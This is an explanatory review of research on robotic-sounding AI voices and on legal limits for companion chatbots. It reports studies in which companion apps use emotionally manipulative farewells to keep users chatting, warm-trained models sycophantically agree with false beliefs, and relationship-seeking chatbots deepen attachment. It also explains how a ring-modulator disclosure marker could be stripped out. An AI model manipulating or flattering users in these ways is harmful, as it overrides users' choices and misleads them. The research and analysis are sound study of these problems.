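A robotic voice could mark a caller as a machine even for someone who missed the spoken disclosure. In early 2025, security expert Bruce Schneier and computer scientist Barath Raghavan proposed such a marker in an essay, republished on Schneier on Security as *AIs and Robots Should Sound Robotic*. They want companies to run the speech of all talking AIs and robots through a ring modulator set to a frequency of around 30 to 80 hertz (cycles per second) and an amplitude of at least 20%.

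Their main reason is that people need to know whether they are talking to a person or to "a robot with an agenda set by the person who controls it". They don't think labels alone can make this clear, because AI speech comes in too many forms. A good marker would have to work in a one-second clip, in any language and culture, without limiting what the AI can say.

Schneier and Raghavan argue that a ring modulator does all this. It needs little computing power, works in real time and, they say, leaves the words intelligible. They also think everyone will recognise the sound, because producers used it for decades to give actors robot voices. The Dalek voices in *Doctor Who*, for example, were actors speaking through a ring modulator set to about 30 Hz. To show how easy the effect is to produce, they had Anthropic's Claude write a 50-line program for it, and they posted clips of an AI-generated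 podcast with the effect at 25% and 40%.

### What a ring modulator does to a voice

A ring modulator multiplies the voice by a steady tone from an oscillator, as *Designed Vocalizations Dataset* (2026) explains. Engineers call this second tone the carrier. If the voice contains a pure tone of frequency *f*, and the carrier has frequency *c*, trigonometry gives the result at any time *t*:

*cos(2πft) × cos(2πct) = ½ cos(2π(f − c)t) + ½ cos(2π(f + c)t)*

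Two tones, each half as strong, replace the original tone, one at *f − c* and the other at *f + c*. A 30 Hz carrier turns a 200 Hz tone, a common pitch for a woman's voice, into tones at 170 Hz and 230 Hz.

A voice also contains overtones at multiples of its basic pitch, such as 400 and 600 Hz. These split too, into 370 and 430 Hz, and 570 and 630 Hz. The new tones are not multiples of 200 Hz, which gives the voice a rough, metallic sound. Old telephone lines cut out most sound below about 300 Hz, so the tones at 170 and 230 Hz would be lost, but the listener would still hear the effect in the overtones.

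Schneier and Raghavan don't define "20 percent" exactly, though they use "amplitude" to mean the depth of the effect. One reasonable interpretation is a blend of 80% original voice and 20% ring-modulated voice. The 200 Hz tone then keeps 0.8 of its strength, and the tones at 170 and 230 Hz each have a strength of 0.1. The same blend is equal to:

*output = voice × (0.8 + 0.2 cos(2πct))*

With a 30 Hz carrier, the voice therefore swings between 0.6 and 1.0 of its full strength thirty times a second.

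Someone who works out the carrier's frequency, depth and timing can also use this formula to remove the effect. The part in brackets never reaches zero, so they can divide the sound by it to recover the original voice. This works for any blend with less than 50% of the modulated voice, including both posted clips. Compression on a phone line would make the recovery less exact, but a fraudster doesn't need a perfect recording.

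### Objections to the ring modulator

Schneier and Raghavan aim their proposal at the voice services that major companies sell, which they think will account for most AI speech. They don't expect scammers to follow it. One reader replied that the proposal would protect people from honest companies and leave them more vulnerable to criminals. If people learn that machines sound robotic, they may be too quick to trust a voice that doesn't. The same could happen with spoken disclosures. The essay has no evidence about how large the problem would be.

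Readers also disputed the claim that the effect leaves speech intelligible. One with some hearing loss found the 40% clip almost too garbled to understand. That clip was set at twice the proposed minimum, but many people who would have to listen to AI phone agents are elderly and may also have hearing loss. Another reader found the sound painful through headphones.

Several readers heard a bad connection or an over-compressed recording instead of a robot. This is a serious problem for phone calls, because a listener who blames the line won't learn that the caller is an AI. Schneier and Raghavan expect people to "catch on quickly", and they may be right if every large company uses the same effect. But the sound is probably a less universal sign of a robot than they think. *Giving Robots a Voice* (2024) used eight effects that are common in robotic voices, and none was a ring modulator. The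 eight included changes of pitch and a vocoder, which imposes the pattern of speech on an artificial sound.

One reader suggested making AI voices dull instead of distorted. The preliminary test for *How Voice and Helpfulness Shape Perceptions in Human-Agent Teams* (2023) gives this some support, because listeners recognised a computer-generated voice with unnatural rhythm and intonation as non-human, without added distortion. A dull voice would be easier to listen to for an hour, but in a one-second clip it might pass for a bored human.

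The proposal would also affect people who have lost their speech to illness and use a synthetic voice as their own. It covers companies that provide voice synthesis "in any form", so a ring modulator would make these people sound like machines. Companies could exempt them, but would then need to check who qualified, such as by asking for medical evidence.

Schneier and Raghavan published example recordings but no listening test, and left the industry to find the best settings. Experiments with other kinds of voices give some idea of whether a robotic voice would make people more cautious.

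### Does a flat voice make people less likely to follow advice?

Some researchers want medical AI to seem plainly non-human, so that patients don't confuse it with a doctor. *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a machine-like voice also changes how people respond to the AI's advice. The 81 participants read descriptions of symptoms, chose one of three diagnoses and rated their confidence. An AI voice then supported their choice or recommended a different one, and they chose again.

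Each recommendation had the same wording in both voices. The human-like voice was expressive, with audible breaths and the German filler "ähm". The machine-like voice was flat, low and slightly slow, but had no ring modulator.

People changed their diagnosis 45.7% of the time when the AI contradicted them and 1.2% of the time when it agreed. The AI's voice had no detectable effect on how often they changed their diagnosis, how confident they were or how long they took, although they perceived the two voices as markedly different.

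The experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect. Each voice contradicted participants only 162 times, so the experiment could have missed even a ten-point difference in how often they changed their minds. The researchers also recruited most participants through their own contacts. They didn't treat any diagnosis as correct, so they couldn't measure whether people were right to follow the AI.

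Earlier research gave some reason to expect an effect. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues cite a survey of studies in which people generally liked and often trusted human-like voices more, though the evidence that such voices are more persuasive was inconsistent. They also cite an experiment in which the quality of a synthetic voice influenced people's choices even though the options were the same.

### Adding a voice to text

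A company can also choose whether its chatbot speaks at all. In the largest experiment on this, *Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2024), 2,165 Americans asked a simulated chatbot 20 prepared questions about health disorders, medication, careers, travel and cooking. Everyone read the same answers, and about half also heard a synthetic female voice read them aloud.

The voice made the system seem slightly more human, by less than one point on a 25-point scale. People who heard it also rated the answers more accurate. But they didn't find the system more trustworthy overall, and they were generally just as likely to say they would check its answers elsewhere.

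People only rated the answers and never had to act on them, so the experiment didn't measure reliance. It also compared a fairly natural voice with no voice, rather than with a robotic one. A silent chatbot might seem less accurate than one with either kind of voice.

Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues later reanalysed the answers of 1,485 of these people by age in *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models* (2026). The voice had a similar effect in every generation. The youngest group, aged 18 to 26, found the system less human and less trustworthy than the others did, whether or not it spoke. This doesn't fit the common worry that young people are the most likely to trust AI, although the study included only adults.

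### The MIT and OpenAI trial

People might respond differently to a voice after weeks of use. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI with 981 people and more than 300,000 messages. The researchers randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations.

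The trial measured four outcomes:

- loneliness
- how much people socialised with other people
- emotional dependence on the chatbot
- problematic use of it.

In the trial, neither the type of voice nor the type of conversation had a significant effect on any of the outcomes. In every group, people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes. People who trusted it more and were more drawn to it tended to be more dependent on it, but the trial can't show whether the trust caused the dependence.

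With about 330 people using each kind of interface, the researchers could have missed a small effect. They also tested a neutral voice rather than a robotic one. Still, if an engaging voice were a major cause of dependence, a four-week randomized trial should have shown some sign of it. The researchers didn't measure whether people followed wrong answers, so the trial can't show whether the voice affects overreliance.

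### Faces and bodies

The effect of a face or body is hard to test on its own, because a system that has one often has a different voice too. *Botson* (2026) compared a cheap social robot with a voice-only assistant. Both ran on GPT-4o, so the quality of their answers should have been similar. People rated the voice-only assistant as much more helpful (4.33 on average, against 2.83 for the robot), but on average they had no preference when asked which they trusted more to give correct or useful answers.

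The difference in helpfulness may have little to do with the robot's body. Participants said the conversation flowed better with the voice-only assistant, especially because its voice sounded more natural. The trust result is only a stated preference, since the question didn't require anyone to act on an answer.

Cohn and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people trusted a computer more when it had a more human-like face. In another study they cite, people trusted a robot less if its eyes changed colour to show what it was doing, for example turning green when it spoke. A designer who removed this honest, machine-like signal to win trust would make the robot harder to understand.

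Both studies predate today's chatbots. They suggest a plainer face could lower trust, but a regulator would also need to know whether it helps people reject wrong answers.

### Should a chatbot say "I"?

In 1993 the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman criticised language that gives technology human qualities, because it could mislead and confuse users and undermine their sense of their own humanity. *HumT DumT* (Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky, 2025) uses his example of a program's opening message. The plain version is "This is a multiple choice exercise", and the most human-like is "Hi! I am going to ask you some questions."

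Some companies once followed similar advice. Apple's design guidance for Siri, which Cohn and colleagues quote, said to avoid personal pronouns. Claypool wanted the law to restrict chatbots' use of "I", and New York's legislature considered a ban for minors before dropping it. One reader of Schneier on Security argued that a chatbot shouldn't use "I" because there is no "I" behind the word, and that leaving the word out would show everyone they were dealing with an AI.

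A defender of "I" can answer that the word only identifies what is producing the sentence. "I can't open that file" is clearer than "The system can't open that file" if the user wants help with another system. Impersonal wording can also sound more authoritative, because people are used to it in encyclopaedias and official letters. A ban on "I" would also rule out "I'm not sure, but...". In earlier research, that phrase made people less likely to accept wrong answers, and an impersonal version might not work as well.

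Cohn and colleagues also varied the pronoun in the same 2024 experiment. Half of the participants got answers that began "Here's what I found", and the others got answers that began "Here's what the system found". The pronoun had no detectable effect on how human or trustworthy the system seemed overall, but it did affect ratings on two topics. When the system said "I", people rated its answers about medication as more accurate and less risky to rely on, and its answers about careers as less accurate and riskier.

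Later researchers have sometimes overstated this result. *Humanizing Machines* (2025) cites it, among other work, for the general claim that "I" and emotive language make answers seem more credible and less risky. The original study found this effect for "I" only in answers about medication.

The experiment is also a weak test of a ban because it changed only one or two words before an otherwise identical answer. A chatbot that says "I loved your essay" is claiming an opinion and a feeling, and removing "I" would remove that claim too. If a ban reduced trust, the loss of such claims might be the reason.

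### Measuring a human-like tone

Cheng and colleagues measured the tone of a whole answer instead of a single word. Their method uses GPT-2, an early language model, to estimate whether a text is more likely to follow "he said" or "she said" than "it said":

*score = log [ P("he said" or "she said", then the text) ÷ P("it said", then the text) ]*

"Hello!" gets a positive score because it comes from people more often than from things, while a line of computer code gets a negative score. Four student annotators made their own judgements of text samples, which broadly agreed with the scores.

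Cheng and colleagues then scored more than 400,000 examples from collections of people's preferences between AI answers. On average, people preferred the less human-like answers. In a smaller user study, participants felt that phrases such as "happy to help" made answers longer and less informative. They could also find it misleading for an AI to claim a human experience, as in "I can imagine that feeling". The researchers also trained a model to use a less human-like tone, and it performed as well as before.

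More human-like answers also scored higher for warmth, social closeness, femininity and low status. The researchers worried that the link with femininity and low status could reinforce stereotypes about women. GPT-2 produced all these scores, so they partly reflect stereotypes in the text it learned from. The measures also overlap, because "she said" counts towards both human-likeness and femininity.

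This research weakens the objection that customers would dislike plain wording. But it didn't measure whether people relied less on plainly worded answers. If people find those answers more informative, they might trust them more, even when the answers are wrong.

### Human-like design in different countries

*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 3,500 people in ten countries. Both used an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and participants knew they were talking to an AI.

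In the first experiment, 1,100 people chatted with a chatbot for about four minutes about everyday subjects such as food. Almost 68% then described it as somewhat or completely human-like. People in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil found it more human-like than people in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea did.

The researchers also asked what had made the chatbot seem human or not. People most often mentioned how the conversation flowed (32%), whether it understood their point of view (24%) and how fast it replied (23%). Fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness, although 75% had rated the chatbot as at least somewhat conscious when asked about it in a survey. They may have considered the idea only because they were asked.

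These answers may explain an apparent conflict with Cheng and colleagues' results. About 76% of participants said they wanted a more human-like AI than the one they had just used. They may have been thinking of a smoother conversation, which they could want while still disliking phrases like "happy to help".

The second experiment tested four versions of the chatbot on 2,400 people in six countries. The researchers varied two groups of features:

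- **Design:** the human-like version had a human emoji, a name such as Alex, an informal tone, and replies of varying speed and length. The machine-like version had a robot emoji and a quick, neutral, consistent style.
- **Sociability:** the sociable version was warm and empathetic, asked friendly follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style. The other kept to facts and the task.

People rated the version with both human-like features about 0.4 points more human on a five-point scale than the version with neither, but they didn't find it more intelligent or competent. The researchers measured trust with a game with real incentives, in which people decided how many of 100 points to entrust to the chatbot. People entrusted almost the same amount to both versions, and the researchers could rule out all but a small difference.

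This is better evidence than a trust rating, but the game measures whether people expect the chatbot to treat them well. Someone could expect that and still doubt its medical advice. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues also warn that their results may not apply to advice about health or money, or to systems with a voice or a body. Because they varied the emoji, name, tone and timing together, the experiment can't show what a human face alone would do.

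Human-like design did make people write more. The chatbot also wrote more, though it wasn't instructed to, and longer messages from either side may have encouraged longer ones from the other. A company that wants longer conversations therefore has a reason to choose human-like design even if the design doesn't increase trust.

The effects seemed to vary by country. Participants in Brazil, Germany and the United States rated the most human-like version as more human, but the difference was not significant in Egypt, India or Japan. Brazilians who used human-like versions reported more trust in AI and were more likely to see the chatbot as a friend. Japanese participants who saw the human-like design without the sociable conversation reported less trust and were less likely to see it as a friend. The researchers suggest that people in Japan may be more familiar with human-like machines and quicker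 to notice when one seems inauthentic.

That explanation is a guess, and the differences are uncertain. Each version had only about 100 people per country. The researchers compared three versions with the plainest one on six outcomes in six countries, which makes 108 comparisons. About five of those would look significant by chance even if the design had no effect anywhere.

People from different cultures can also interpret the same wording differently. *Humanizing Machines* cites research in which Americans took "maybe" as a polite way to soften a statement, while Koreans found it evasive. The same phrase could therefore make a chatbot sound suitably cautious in one country and dishonest in another.

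### Seeming human and being trusted

In these experiments, design features changed how human a system seemed more reliably than how much people trusted it.

| Feature | Effect on how human it seemed | Effect on trust or behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| **Expressive voice instead of a flat one** (Röthlingshöfer and colleagues) | People perceived the voices as markedly different | No detectable effect on following advice |
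| **Speech added to text** (Cohn and colleagues) | Slightly more human | Answers seemed more accurate, but overall trust didn't change; reliance not measured |
| **"I" instead of "the system"** (Cohn and colleagues) | No detectable effect | Mixed effects by topic; reliance not measured |
| **Human-like design and sociability together** (Schimmelpfennig and colleagues) | More human | No overall change in trust; reliance on answers not measured |

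One possible reason is that trust depends more on whether a system seems competent. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, studied more than 2,000 interactions between people and language models. Competence predicted trust but not how human a model seemed. Warmth predicted both, so rules about expressing feelings might affect trust more than rules about voices.

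If this is right, a robotic voice alone would change trust very little. A ring modulator might still lower trust by making a system sound poorly made or faulty, but people would then doubt its right answers as well as its wrong ones.

Schneier and Raghavan mainly wanted people to recognise a machine, though, and these experiments can't show whether a ring modulator would help with that. A better test would be to phone study volunteers without telling them beforehand whether a human or an AI would call. Some would hear a natural AI voice, some the same voice with a spoken disclosure, and some the voice through a ring modulator. The researchers would then ask who or what had called and what the caller had said. They would need to include people with hearing loss and people who don't know robotic voices from science fiction.

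## Do limits on emotional expression and repeated reminders protect users of companion chatbots?

A law can limit one kind of emotional expression by companion chatbots without limiting others. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that she has lost her job, and then says she is going to bed. The chatbot could reply "That sounds really hard", which is warm but doesn't claim a feeling. It could also say "I'm heartbroken for you", which does claim one, or "Please don't leave me alone tonight", which uses her attachment to keep her in the conversation.

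### How often do chatbots behave like companions?

*INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) presents 368 test messages like those people seeking companionship might send a chatbot, with themes drawn from Reddit posts about bonds with AI. In one message, the user thanks the chatbot for being the only one who truly understands them.

The researchers sent the messages to four general-purpose models in use in mid-2025: Gemma-3, Phi-4, o3-mini and Claude-4 Sonnet. A fifth model, Qwen-3, rated the replies for traits that encourage companionship, such as excessive agreement, human-like claims and attempts to keep the user talking. It also rated them for traits that set boundaries, such as suggesting a human friend or refusing to act as a person.

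All four models encouraged companionship more than they set boundaries. Gemma-3 did this the most and Phi-4 the least. Claude-4 Sonnet was the most likely to resist when users treated it as a friend or partner. But when users described problems such as anxiety or loneliness, it set roughly as few boundaries as Gemma-3.

The ratings for different traits overlapped little, so a model that agrees too readily does not necessarily claim to have feelings. This supports treating the behaviours separately in law. The scores are rough, because one AI assigned them all and each message came without any earlier conversation. Some of the traits are harmless in small amounts. For example, a chatbot that asks an anxious person a follow-up question may score as trying to keep them talking.

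### Does a warm tone make a chatbot less accurate?

The best evidence on warm tone concerns accuracy, not attachment. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote the AI's replies in real conversations to sound warmer, while trying to keep the content the same. They then further trained five models released in 2024, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations. They asked the original and warm versions questions with known answers about trivia, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

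The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the test. The table shows how many percentage points the warmth training added to these error rates.

| What the user wrote | Extra wrong answers from the warm models |
|---|---|
| A plain question | 7.4 points |
| A question with an expression of admiration for the AI | 5.2 points |
| A question with an expression of sadness | 11.9 points |
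| A question with a mistaken belief about the answer | 11 points |
| A question with a mistaken belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

In one of the paper's examples, a user who is feeling down says he thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects him, while the warm one sympathises and agrees. The abstract puts the increase in errors at 10 to 30 points, which is higher than the average increase for plain questions.

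Further training of any kind can damage a model, so the researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. The changes in their error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. The warm models mostly did as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who ran only those tests would miss the problem. An earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), reports that instructing two of the models to be warm, rather than training them to be, had a smaller and less consistent effect.

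The rewritten replies contained validating language as well as sympathy, and validating someone is close to agreeing with them. Part of the loss of accuracy may therefore come from teaching the models to agree. If so, companies might be able to train models to be kind without making them less accurate. A rule against agreeing with users' mistakes would be more precise than a rule about tone, but a regulator would have to determine which beliefs were mistaken.

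The experiment also tested only models, so it can't show how many people would have believed the wrong answers. It still matters for companion chatbots, because their users are especially likely to mention that they are sad.

### Four weeks with a chatbot that seeks a relationship

To find out what emotional expression does to people, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied it like the dose of a drug. They worked with Llama-3.1-70B, a model from 2024. Inside a language model, long lists of numbers represent the text it is processing. The researchers found a direction in those numbers, called a steering vector (*v*), that made the model seek a relationship with the user. They then added some multiple of it:

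*new internal state = original internal state + λ × v*

At λ = 1 the model was very warm and talked as though it had feelings and a life of its own. At λ = −1 it was cold and formal, and at λ = 0 it behaved as usual. Users can't override this setting through conversation as easily as they can override written instructions.

The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five settings. Participants chatted about either personal matters or politics for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people chatted only once and answered questions a month later.

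The table compares people who used a relationship-seeking model (λ above 0) with people who used a relationship-avoiding one (λ below 0). The first four outcomes use scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Difference with a relationship-seeking model |
|---|---|
| Sadness when conversations ended | 6.0 points higher |
| Feeling understood by the AI | 10.3 points higher |
| Wanting AI companionship in future | 5.8 points higher |
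| Belief that AI really is conscious | 4.9 points higher |
| Emotional health | No detectable difference |
| Social health, including loneliness | No detectable difference |

At first, people rated the relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than the colder ones. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people had come to find the colder models more engaging. Yet sadness at the end of conversations grew over the month, and faster with the relationship-seeking models.

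About 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues treat as an early sign of dependence. They estimate that one more person would show this pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one. They identified the pattern from trends in participants' ratings, and it is not a diagnosis.

These results are the strongest support for limiting what a chatbot says about feelings and relationships. The engaging voice in the MIT and OpenAI trial had no significant effect on dependence. The results also partly support Suleyman's prediction that expressive AI will spread belief in AI consciousness, though most participants still thought AI wasn't conscious, and a single conversation had no detectable effect on whether they believed it was.

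The trial also suggests that a law banning only the most extreme displays of emotion could increase users' attachment, because a company might respond by choosing a moderate setting. Attachment was highest at λ = 0.5, and people found the most effusive model off-putting. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was already at about λ = 0.28.

The steering vector combined humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and interest in the user, so the trial can't show which of these caused the attachment. A ban on chatbots claiming to have feelings might remove most of the effect or very little.

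The researchers tested memory separately by letting some of the models use earlier conversations. Access to them made people see the chatbot as slightly more like a friend but had no detectable effect on most outcomes. The trial therefore gives little support to the limits on memory in New York and California, at least for adults over one month.

### What happens when users say goodbye

Companion apps have a commercial reason to delay users who are about to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how often six popular apps did so. In 200 conversations on each app, GPT-4o played a user who exchanged four messages with a chatbot and then said goodbye.

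On five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies used emotional manipulation, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. Some replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon, and others suggested that the chatbot would suffer if the user left. The sixth app, Flourish, which a public benefit corporation runs for users' wellbeing, never used manipulation.

The researchers then tested whether these replies work. They had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion based on GPT-4 for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot gave one of six replies, and people could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

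| Chatbot's reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Extra time | Intention to stop using the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral farewell | 0.2 | 16 seconds | 46 |
| It has "one more thing" to say | 3.6 | 98 seconds | 43 |
| It pretends to grab the user's arm | 1.6 | 63 seconds | 74 |
| It complains that the user hasn't answered | 1.5 | 55 seconds | 60 |
| It says the user is leaving too early | 1.0 | 43 seconds | 48 |
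| It says it exists only for the user and needs them | 0.9 | 42 seconds | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people chatting longer than the neutral one. Curiosity explained why people stayed after the "one more thing" reply. Anger explained some of the extra messages after other replies, as people told the chatbot off. Many people also answered out of politeness, even while repeating that they wanted to go. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained why people stayed.

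The most effective hook for keeping users in a conversation doesn't claim to have feelings or express need. Washington's list for minors clearly covers "I need you" but may not cover "one more thing", while China's rule on letting users leave covers both.

Companies already have a reason to drop pleading and grabbing, since these tactics made people want to abandon the app. They have less reason to drop the curiosity hook, which kept people longest and did not significantly increase their wish to leave the app for good. A law would therefore make the most difference by restricting tactics like the curiosity hook, which customers are least likely to complain about.

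A delay of a minute or two in a paid experiment does not show dependence. De Freitas and colleagues found that the curiosity hook worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so it doesn't require an existing bond. They did not test whether people who encounter such hooks every night become more attached or lose sleep. But the case for banning these tactics doesn't depend entirely on those harms, because the tactics also override the user's just-stated choice to leave.

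### What might users lose?

Companion chatbots help some people, and limits on emotional expression could reduce that help. De Freitas and colleagues cite their earlier research, in which AI companions reduced loneliness, mainly by making people feel heard. A chatbot may be able to make people feel heard without saying it has feelings.

Kirk and colleagues provide the most relevant comparison, because they varied the emotional expression itself. Relationship-seeking models improved people's mood after a conversation by 2.5 points more than relationship-avoiding ones, but this benefit faded over the month. They were no better at reducing loneliness or improving general wellbeing. The average adult would therefore probably lose little if chatbots were less expressive, but people who have nobody else to talk to could lose more.

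A very cold design can also upset users. At the end of the trial, 44% of participants chose to say goodbye to their chatbot. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other versions. That 15.8% is only around 25 people if the five groups were about the same size, but it suggests that a rule should not push companies towards the coldest possible style.

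Survey evidence is harder to interpret. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. Those who used it mainly for companionship reported lower wellbeing, especially if they used it intensively or confided a lot. Yet overall, people who used chatbots more intensively reported higher wellbeing.

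People with fewer friends were more likely to want companionship from the app, so some may have been unhappy before they started using it. The researchers found no evidence that using a chatbot for company weakened the link between having few friends and lower wellbeing.

Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that an AI classifier had judged likely to come from people aged 13 to 17. The posts described comfort, chances to explore identity, and practice for difficult conversations with real people, but also dependence and disrupted schoolwork. New York's ban on posing as a human character could prevent some of that practice along with the dependence.

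### The argument against reminders

Reminders limit nothing that a chatbot says between them. They are supposed to work by changing what the user thinks. In February 2026, two American researchers argued that this could fail or do harm. Linnea Laestadius studies public health at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and Celeste Campos-Castillo studies media and technology at Michigan State University. They made the argument in an opinion paper, so it is a reading of other people's research and not a new experiment. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* sets out the main steps:

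1. Laws that require reminders assume that people will become less attached if a chatbot tells them again that it isn't human.
2. People who are attached to chatbots already know this, and knowing it has not stopped them.
3. People often confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so won't judge or tease them. Confiding makes people feel closer, so a reminder could strengthen the attachment.
4. A reminder can also hurt someone who feels isolated, by stressing that the one companion who makes them feel supported isn't a person.
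5. The risk depends on what the user is talking about, so researchers need to find out when chatbots should send reminders and when they should hold them back.

They worry most about suicide, because someone who hears that a companion doesn't exist in this reality may want to leave this reality to join it. They point to the final message of a young person who died. In the interview *Ask the expert* (Higley, 2026), Campos-Castillo discussed two teenagers who had written about moving to another reality. She acknowledged it was unclear whether such ideas had led to risky chatbot use or whether distress had caused both.

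Laestadius and Campos-Castillo accept that reminders may be useful in some contexts, and expect them to do less harm in less emotional conversations. A fixed three-hour timer triggers a reminder regardless of how emotional the conversation is, so it could interrupt a crossword or a conversation about a bereavement.

### Which steps have researchers tested?

Good evidence supports the claim that attached users already know they are talking to a machine. The heavy users Manoli and colleagues interviewed formed deep attachments while denying that chatbots had "real" human qualities. In the Reddit posts that Namvarpour, Chang and Razi studied, users felt guilt, grief or a sense of obligation towards the AI even though they knew it was artificial.

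But both groups of researchers studied people who were already using chatbots heavily or writing about their bonds with them, so they would have missed anyone who lost interest when they remembered that the chatbot was software. The findings show that knowing this doesn't always prevent attachment, but not that it never reduces attachment.

The claim that reminders could deepen attachment is much less certain. Campos-Castillo cites decades of research showing that confiding brings people closer, but this doesn't establish that reminders make people confide more. Kirk and colleagues' trial provides slight, indirect evidence that they don't. People felt about 2.5 points less comfortable confiding in the relationship-avoiding models than in the relationship-seeking ones, but the models differed in tone and the researchers didn't test reminders.

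The claim about distress rests on individual tragedies and on reports that users feel sad because their companion isn't human. The AI banner that Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues tested did not detectably make people feel less cared for. However, their participants may have had friends to turn to, and an isolated person could react differently.

An experiment from October 2026 more directly addresses whether telling people about a chatbot's nature makes it less appealing as a companion. For *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, Banks and Li (2026) recruited 46 people at places such as fairs, shops and a museum. Half read that a Replika character called Jackie had a deep mind and emotions, and the rest read that it was a program without any mind or emotion. Everyone then chatted with Jackie for 15 minutes and rated its potential as a companion.

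People who had read the "mindless" description saw less potential for feeling in tune with Jackie (p = 0.04). The description had no clear effect on whether they thought the relationship could be meaningful or help them grow. Both groups were sceptical, and only two of the 46 participants regularly used an AI companion.

This gives supporters of reminders a little encouragement. The sample was very small, and when people described Jackie in their own words, the two groups hardly differed, so many may not have absorbed the description they were given. Banks and Li also tested first impressions, whereas a reminder has to affect an established relationship. And because they compared a description that praised Jackie's mind with one that denied it, the praise alone may have caused the difference.

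People may also stop noticing a reminder they have seen hundreds of times. Someone who chats for two hours every day would see at least 365 reminders a year under New York's law, and 1,460 under the original GUARD Act. None of the experiments above measured how quickly people get used to them. Short tests could mislead. In Kirk and colleagues' study, much of the difference in appeal between the models disappeared within twenty sessions. The effect of a reminder could similarly fade within a month, or it could build up slowly.

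### Minors and people who lose track of what is real

Supporters of reminders can reply that most users, but not all, already know they are talking to a machine. Young children may not understand what a chatbot is, and some adults have reportedly developed delusions during emotional relationships with chatbots. Even if a reminder is useless to most users, it could be worthwhile if it helped a few and took the others only a moment to read.

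Supporters of reminders can also argue that users' knowledge that they are talking to a machine fades, even if they would still answer correctly when asked what it is. Alex Bores made a similar case for New York's reminders. Kirk and colleagues' trial supports his argument, because a month with a relationship-seeking model made people more inclined to believe that AI is conscious.

A user can accept the reminder "You are not talking to a human" and still believe that the AI loves them. A reminder that the AI has no feelings would address that belief directly, but nobody can yet say whether it would be true. Campos-Castillo told Higley that New York requires companion chatbots to remind users that the AI can't feel human emotion, but the enacted law doesn't require this.

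Even a direct denial may not help someone with delusions. A person who believes that a company is silencing a conscious being could take the denial as proof of the silencing. Ending the conversation or bringing in another person might help them more than a pop-up reminder.

Teenagers may benefit more from reminders about the time they spend chatting than from reminders that the chatbot is a machine. Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues studied 318 Reddit posts about Character.AI by people who gave their age as 13 to 17 (*Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives*, 2026). Many described losing sleep, falling behind at school, or quitting and then relapsing. Those who stopped often did so after recognising the harm, returning to offline life, or becoming frustrated with new restrictions on the app.

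Discovering that the characters were artificial was not among these common reasons. A message such as "You have been here for three hours" could help someone recognise the harm, as could China's two-hour reminder and California's suggestion to take a break, but this is a guess. The researchers searched for posts containing words such as "addict" and "quit", so the posts can't show how common these problems are or whether a prompt would have made anyone stop sooner.

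### Direct evidence and inference

The limits have very different amounts of evidence behind them.

| Limit | What researchers have measured | What supporters still have to infer |
|---|---|---|
| **Less warmth** | Warm training made 2024 models less accurate | That users would make fewer mistakes |
| **Fewer claims of feelings and less relationship-seeking** | Less attachment and less belief in AI consciousness, when both changed together | That banning the claims alone would be enough |
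| **No manipulative farewells** | People left sooner | That leaving sooner prevents dependence |
| **No memory of earlier conversations** | Little effect on most outcomes over four weeks | That memory matters more over longer periods or for minors |
| **Repeated reminders** | A description of the AI as mindless slightly reduced one aspect of its appeal to new users | That reminders weaken existing attachments and don't cause distress |

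The case for banning manipulative farewells is the strongest, because researchers tested nearly the same behaviour that a law would prohibit and users lose nothing by being able to leave. Limits on relationship-seeking are supported by a longer and larger trial, but legislators have to guess which parts of the behaviour to ban. Reminders are the most widespread of these measures in American law but have the weakest evidence that they protect users, though the evidence that they do harm is equally weak.

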